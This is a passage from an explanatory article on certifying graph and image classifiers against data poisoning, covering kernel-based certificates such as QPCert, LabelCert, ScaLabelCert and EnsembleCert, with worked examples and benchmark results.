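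With a budget of 5°, the lowest prediction the attacker can achieve is +0.18. The angle between the training inputs can be anything from 50° to 70°, so their similarity is between 0.359 and 0.586. This similarity appears in the conditions for both training examples, but the program stores it in two separate variables, Z₁₂ and Z₂₁. It can therefore use 0.359 in one condition and 0.586 in the other, which gives weights of 1.72 and 2.01 and a prediction of −0.05. Because this prediction is negative, the program can't certify a budget of 5°. It can certify budgets only up to about 4.4°.

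With C = 0.5, the problem disappears because neither training output can reach the margin of 1. Both weights therefore stay at 0.5 whatever the similarity is, and the program certifies every budget below 10°. Strong regularization can thus make the model more stable and the bound tighter.

### Results on graphs

The program grows with the number of labelled examples, so Gosch and colleagues chose a task where labels are scarce. A graph neural network classifies linked items, called nodes, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. In the dataset Cora-ML, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations, and the features are 384 numbers computed from each abstract. The main experiments use the two largest classes of Cora-ML (1,235 papers) and the two largest of WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles (4,660 nodes). In both, only 10 nodes per class have labels. A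 third dataset consists of random graphs with 200 nodes, 80 of them labelled.

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and for which the program proves that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. It stayed well above zero for small perturbation budgets, even when the attacker could alter the features of every labelled node. Certificates that allow arbitrary changes to each controlled example would give a certified accuracy of 0% in this case, because an attacker who can rewrite the whole training set can produce any prediction.

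In this setting, every graph network had higher certified accuracy than a fully connected network that ignores the links. When the attacker could instead alter a tenth of the unlabelled papers in Cora-ML, nearly all the graph networks still did better for budgets up to 0.1 per feature, even though the fully connected network doesn't use unlabelled papers in training. In the random graphs, adding links raised certified accuracy for small budgets but lowered it for large ones, perhaps because links dilute small changes and spread large ones.

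The bound is not equally tight for all architectures, so comparisons between them need some caution. The limits on the kernel entries can be exact for networks without a nonlinear activation but not for ReLU networks. Gosch and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the strong results of SGC, a graph network without nonlinear activations.

A standard gradient attack, which differentiated through the SVM's training, tested how tight the certificate was. On the random graphs, accuracy under attack was close to the certified accuracy for small budgets, so both must be close to the true worst-case accuracy there. For larger budgets the two differed more, which may be due to the relaxation, to the attack missing the worst perturbation, or to both.

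Certifying one node took a few seconds to a minute with two classes. With all seven classes of Cora-ML and 20 labels per class, it took up to ten hours, and QPCert could certify only smaller budgets.

### Attacks on labels

If an attacker changes only the labels, the kernel entries stay the same, and the step that loosens QPCert's bound is unnecessary. Label attacks are a realistic concern because, as Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) point out in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, labels for graph data often come from automated processes or crowds of online workers, some of whom may be malicious.

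Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) report in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* that one of these attacks uses the NTK as a surrogate for a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of graph network, and trains the surrogate with a regression loss. Flipping a single label could reduce a GCN's accuracy by over 17% on a small version of Cora-ML. Lingam and colleagues report that their two new attacks are up to about 8% stronger than the best earlier one. In a 2023 workshop version of the work, they also found that label changes designed for one model harmed many others.

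### Exact answers for changed labels

Sabanayagam and colleagues' certificate, LabelCert, uses the same optimality conditions as QPCert. The unknown products are now between a weight αᵢ and a label ỹᵢ, which can only be +1 or −1. Linear constraints can represent such a product exactly. For z = αᵢỹᵢ they are

−αᵢ ≤ z ≤ αᵢ and αᵢ − C(1 − ỹᵢ) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + ỹᵢ) − αᵢ.

The constraints force z to equal αᵢ when ỹᵢ is +1 and −αᵢ when ỹᵢ is −1, so the program finds the true minimum. If that minimum is negative, the solution also gives a set of labels that changes the prediction.

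The two-class version of Cora-ML has 20 labels, so a 5% budget allows one label flip. With one flip, certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, the most robust of the graph networks, 52.8% for GraphSAGE, another graph network, and 22.7% for the fully connected network. With four flips, it was zero for all of them. The certificate is exact, so for every test paper some set of four flips changes the prediction.

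Those figures let the attacker choose different flips for each test paper, but a developer trains only once, on one set of labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also compute a collective certificate, which finds the largest number of test predictions that a single set of flips can change. The table shows the share of predictions that survive on Cora-ML, using 50 test papers and averaging over five random splits:

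| Network | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 89.6% | 62.4% | 45.6% |
| SGC | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| GCN | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Fully connected | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |

The results vary a lot between splits (by about 11 percentage points for the GCN with two flips), so the ranking of the three graph networks is uncertain, but the fully connected network is clearly the least robust to one flip.

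Sabanayagam and colleagues found that the graph networks they compared still kept over 40% of their predictions with four flips, and that a fifth flip reduced the share for SGC and APPNP by only 0.8 points. They found similar plateaus on other datasets and leave the cause open. One possible cause is that a few flips can make the model predict the same class for nearly every paper. That changes about half the predictions when the classes are similar in size, and changing the rest would require reversing the model's rule instead of just biasing it toward one class.

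LabelCert needs three 0-or-1 variables per label and in practice works only for datasets with up to a few hundred labelled points. In October 2026, *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, which proposes a defence, still described label attacks on graphs as underexplored.

### Certifying regression by sorting

The problem is much easier for kernel regression because its prediction is linear in the labels. The regularized formula is

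f(x) = K(x, X)(K(X, X) + ρI)⁻¹ y = h₁y₁ + h₂y₂ + … + hₙyₙ.

The numbers h₁ to hₙ depend on the inputs but not on the labels, so flipping label yᵢ lowers f(x) by 2hᵢyᵢ. If f(x) is positive, an attacker can change its sign with the fewest flips by flipping the labels with the largest contributions hᵢyᵢ until those contributions add up to more than half of f(x). No other choice of the same number of labels lowers the prediction further, so sorting the contributions gives the exact minimum number of flips.

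As an example, take four training inputs at −45°, −15°, 15° and 45°, all with label +1, and a new input at 0°. The ReLU kernel gives:

| Regularization ρ | h for inputs at ±15° | h for inputs at ±45° | Prediction | After flipping the label at 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.546 | −0.045 | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.140 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

Without regularization, one label flip is enough to change the prediction's sign. With ρ = 1, it takes two, because the prediction depends more evenly on all four labels. But regularization can also make the prediction less robust. If the inputs at ±45° have label −1, the prediction withstands one flip with ρ = 0 but none with ρ = 1, because regularization gives more relative weight to these more distant inputs, which now have the opposite label.

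Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, use this method in a certificate called ScaLabelCert. They also extend it to the SVM by making C small. If C times the sum of |K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| over all j is at most 1 for every training example i, then every weight equals C, whatever the labels are. The proof is short. Raising αᵢ changes the SVM's training objective at the rate

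Σⱼ yᵢyⱼαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 1,

which can't be positive under this condition. The objective is therefore lowest when every weight is as large as possible. The prediction is then the sign of Σ yᵢK(x, xᵢ), and sorting again gives the exact number of flips. For several classes, the same approach works on the difference between the scores of two classes. The time is roughly proportional to the number of training examples, so this was the first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks to reach MNIST and CIFAR-10.

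The small-C model just adds up similarities, much as the network does in the first moments of training. It works on CIFAR-10 because Mohgaonkar and colleagues give it features instead of raw images. The features come from a separate network trained with SimCLR, which uses no labels, so flipped labels can't affect them. The certified network on top has one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation. Without biases, its NTK is twice the inner product of the features. The CIFAR-10 results therefore certify what amounts to a linear classifier on fixed features, rather than a deep network trained on labelled photographs.

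### Combining certificates by vote

The earlier method for large datasets is the voting defence mentioned above, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021. Because its classifiers train on separate parts of the data, a flipped label affects only one of them. The method assumes the worst case, in which one flip is enough to change a classifier's vote. If nine classifiers all vote for the correct class, an attacker has to change five votes, so the method certifies that the prediction will withstand four flips.

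This assumption is very pessimistic when each part contains thousands of examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues first use ScaLabelCert to bound how many flips each classifier can withstand. EnsembleCert then finds the smallest total number of flips that changes the result of the vote. If each of the nine classifiers needs at least 40 flips, the attacker needs at least 200, and EnsembleCert certifies the vote against 199.

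On CIFAR-10, with kernel regression and strong regularization (ρ = 100), the new method certified a median of 219 flips among correctly classified test images with 10 parts. The older method certified 173 with 1,000 parts, so the new method certified about 26.5% more with a hundredth as many classifiers. On MNIST with ρ = 0.1, the median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

The advantage of few parts depends on the regularization. With ρ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a few flips could change even a classifier trained on a large part, and the median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. The trend reversed between ρ = 1 and ρ = 5.

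With strong enough regularization, splitting the data can be worse than not splitting it. A single small-C classifier on CIFAR-10 kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 label flips (2% of the labels), while Levine and Feizi certified no test image beyond 500. On handwritten 1s versus 7s, a single kernel regression still had nearly 80% certified accuracy when the best ensemble, at the same number of flips, had none.

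### From the kernel to an actual network

All three certificates are proofs about a kernel method. In the SVM versions, the output of a wide finite network differs from the SVM's by at most order (ln h)/√h, where h is the smallest layer width, with a probability that approaches 1 as h grows. This bound shrinks slowly, from 0.22 at width 1,000 to 0.09 at width 10,000, ignoring an unknown constant. The certificate holds for the finite network only if the certified minimum exceeds the gap between the two outputs, so a minimum just above zero does not guarantee that the network's prediction will stay the same.

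The probability is over the random starting weights, with the training set held fixed. That is enough if the attacker chooses the data before the developer draws the weights. An attacker who knew the weights in advance could look for a training set on which that network departs from the kernel approximation.

The SVM certificates also assume the penalty on the last layer's weights, which, as explained earlier, loses its effect as the network widens.

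Kernel regression has a further problem, even at infinite width, because its formula leaves out the random term described earlier. In the two-point example with a budget of 5°, the average prediction can't fall below +0.18, but the standard deviation is about 0.12. At the worst allowed perturbation, roughly 7% of very wide networks trained with squared loss would still give a negative output. A developer can remove this random term by subtracting the network's starting output from its predictions.

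These proofs all hold the kernel function fixed, so none covers a network that learns features. The NTK experiments certify the infinite-width kernel but don't check whether the result holds for finite networks trained on perturbed data.

### Certificates for finite networks

Levine and Feizi's vote works with any kind of classifier, including networks that learn features, and needs no assumption about width. Its guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single network trained on all the data. The guarantee depends on how many examples an attacker changes, not on how much each one changes, so it gives no protection against a faint change to every image, such as Yuan and Wu's. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the training data or labels and certifies the resulting averaged classifier, so it also requires the developer to use a different model.

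A method that Sosnin and colleagues published in 2025 certifies a single finite network directly. At each training step, it computes a range containing every value the weights could have under any allowed change to the data. The ranges stay valid when the network learns features, but they widen with every step. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the ranges can become too wide to be useful after a few steps, especially with many classes, and Sosnin and colleagues had tested the method only on small fully connected networks.

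Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared Sosnin and colleagues' method with ScaLabelCert on the same SimCLR features of CIFAR-10, using a linear layer trained for two passes through the data. ScaLabelCert had much higher certified accuracy at every setting they tried. However, its guarantee covers an infinitely wide network, while the other method's weaker guarantee covers the network that the developer trained. EnsembleCert can use either kind of certificate for its individual classifiers. With Sosnin and colleagues' ranges, it still certified substantially more than the older vote did, but the computation was so demanding that Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested only small numbers of parts.
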